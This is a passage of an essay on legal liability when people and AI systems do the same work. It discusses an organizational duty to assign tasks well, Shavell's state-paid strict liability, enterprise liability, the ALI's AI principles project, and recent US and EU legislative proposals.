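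Under a duty to assign a task well, a court would judge a hospital, employer or fleet owner by how sensibly it decided who does what. Courts have already moved toward such a duty. They hold owners liable for lending a car to someone they know is unfit to drive, and they have faulted a hospital for not buying monitors that its own specialists wanted. The duty falls on the organization, which usually makes the decision, whereas the UK taskforce's test concerns the professional who did not use AI.

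The duty can also apply to an organization that relies on machines too much. Suppose a delivery company runs 900 ordinary routes and 100 icy mountain routes. A careful human driver causes $600 of harm a year on either kind of route. A driverless van causes $100 on an ordinary route but $1,200 on an icy one, and costs $300 a year more to run. The company should automate the ordinary routes, because it would spend $300 to prevent $500 of harm on each. If it also automated the mountain routes, it would spend $300 more on each and cause $600 more harm. Under Abbott's rule, a court would compare human drivers with the vans, but that comparison would not stop the company from automating the mountain routes.

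This is much fairer to employees than a machine standard. A radiologist who read a scan carefully would not be negligent, but the hospital might be for relying on her alone. The patient could then recover damages from the hospital, so fewer patients would go without compensation just because a person had treated them. Some still would where the hospital had a good reason to use a person, for instance because the software did badly on patients like them.

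Proving that the choice caused the injury would be harder. On the ordinary routes, people do six times as much harm as vans. If the accidents are about equally serious, and the vans' accidents are ones people would also have had, five in six of the people's accidents would not have happened with a van, so a victim could show that a van would probably have avoided hers. If vans were only 40 percent safer, no victim could win on statistics alone, even though the company's choice had injured many of them. A reconstruction of the particular crash might still help, as when Waymo modeled how a person would have driven in Santa Monica.

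Courts may also find it hard to decide what a good assignment is. Ben-Shahar and Porat mention judging firms by a "reasonable hiring policy" but think such a policy would be very hard to define because so many things affect it. A hospital, for example, might reasonably keep some scans for radiologists so that they learn to catch the software's mistakes. A court would do best to intervene only when the organization had strong evidence, such as a fleet's own crash records. The duty would also have little effect on private motorists, who choose for themselves whether to drive. They would still pay nothing for accidents that only a machine could have avoided, unless a court found the decision to drive unreasonable.

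### Doing without a comparator

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, would avoid choosing whose competence sets the standard. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), he proposes a form of strict liability in which the damages go to the state instead of the victim.

He starts with a collision between two driverless cars that costs each owner $25,000. Under ordinary strict liability, each owner pays the other $25,000 and ends up $25,000 poorer, as if there were no liability. But the accident cost $50,000 in total, so each has too little reason to buy a safer car or to travel less. If both instead pay $25,000 to the state and also bear their own losses, each faces the full $50,000. Making the manufacturers pay the state has the same effect, because they would pass on the cost as a fee for each mile.

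The fee matters because travel creates risk. In Shavell's model, a person who doubles her mileage doubles her encounters with other cars, however safe her own car is. Under a negligence rule, nobody pays for that extra risk if every car meets the standard. Shavell also doubts that courts could set good standards for driverless cars. They would have to decide whether sensors should detect black ice, how cars should communicate with each other, and how thoroughly a manufacturer should test a new material. A company that pays for every accident has a reason to make all of these decisions well, along with any that a judge would overlook.

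The scheme would work in the middle-lane collision too. The woman would bear her own $40,000 and pay the state $10,000, and the company would bear its $10,000 and pay the state $40,000. Each would be $50,000 worse off whether or not she had looked over her shoulder, so a court would not need to decide what a careful person or a good machine would have done.

This gives both sides the right incentives, but it leaves a careful driver with a $50,000 loss from an accident that only the company could have prevented. Shavell answers that people can insure against their own losses more cheaply than they can sue. That is reasonable for people with insurance, but someone who can't afford it would lose the right to sue whoever injured her, and many people consider that right the main purpose of tort law.

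The scheme also gives both sides a reason to hide accidents, since the woman and the taxi company would together save $50,000 if the state never found out. Shavell expects driverless cars to record their accidents automatically, but he doubts the scheme would suit other activities, where concealment is easier and the benefits may be smaller. If one side suffers nearly all the harm, as in a hospital, ordinary strict liability already makes the other side pay for nearly all of it.

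In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes a simpler rule, under which the companies that make and deploy AI would pay for all physical injuries arising from its use, whether or not anyone was careless. Victims of driverless cars would be better off than under any of the comparators. But if courts still judged people in negligence, people and machines would still have separate standards, and companies could still save money by keeping people on a task when the machine is only slightly safer. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes applying strict liability to all AI and calls the idea a "siren song".

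Strict liability is also hard to apply to diagnosis. When two cars collide, the collision plainly caused the damage. When software misses a tumor, the cancer was already there, and the software harmed the patient only if it should have found the tumor. A rule that made hospitals pay for every missed cancer would cover tumors that no person or machine could have seen. To exclude those, a court would have to decide which reader should have found a given tumor, which again requires a comparator.

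### What lawmakers and law reformers propose

In *Untangling AI Liability* (February 2026), Abraham and Sharkey observe that over centuries tort law has moved from a great variety of rules toward a nearly uniform standard of care. They think AI calls for variety again, with negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation applying depending on the use and the type of harm. They doubt that the opacity of AI is the main obstacle, because a court can often judge what a system did without knowing how it reached its decision.

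Their argument supports two standards only indirectly. They want different rules for different uses of AI, such as driverless cars and chatbots, but the harder question here is whether a person and a machine doing the same job should face different rules. They do show that courts chose uniform rules over time and so can depart from them for a good reason. They leave open whether courts can manage different rules within what looks like a single subject.

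The American Law Institute is working on a project to guide judges on civil liability for AI. Its council approved the project in October 2024, according to the institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, and the advisers include judges and professors, as well as lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The project will begin with bodily injury and property damage, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. It will produce a set of principles because there are too few AI cases for a restatement.

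Mark Geistfeld, the New York University law professor who leads the drafting, suggested that AI agents dealing with people, for instance in online transactions, could be held to "the standard of human reasonable care" (interview in Consumer Finance Monitor, *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, May 2026). People need to be able to predict how the other side will behave, and a court could judge an agent's behavior by this standard without looking inside it. Where proof is still too hard, he expects courts to need narrowly targeted strict liability rules.

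Geistfeld limited this suggestion to systems that replace human labor but are not meant to improve safety. Predictability also matters on the road, but there it justifies a human standard only as a minimum, because the taxi company in the middle lane could meet that standard with its slow software.

The Institute's drafters are addressing the companies that supply AI before its users, so courts will not soon have guidance from the principles on how to judge a doctor or driver who works without it. Geistfeld expects the whole project to take at least a decade, although courts may cite early drafts. His co-drafter, Ketan Ramakrishnan, thinks tort law will not be enough for the most advanced systems and calls for regulators or independent experts with the power to investigate and reduce the risks before harm occurs.

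Legislators have mostly tried to make AI companies easier to sue. California's Assembly Bill 316, passed in 2025, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm or that the harm was not foreseeable, and the law sets no standard for how well the system should have performed. A Rhode Island bill comes closer to comparing the AI with a person. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, if a claim normally depends on a person's state of mind, courts would presume under the bill that the AI had the state of mind needed for liability, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

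In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Neither proposal is law. As described, the SAFE AI Act's rule depends on what the developer intended, not on how a careful person or a better model would have acted.

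The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims prove that someone's carelessness with AI had injured them, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for such legislation after recent incidents involving AI agents, some during testing, before the agents went on the market. Without such a law, a patient who sues a hospital for having a person, or a machine, read a scan will have to rely on her own country's law.
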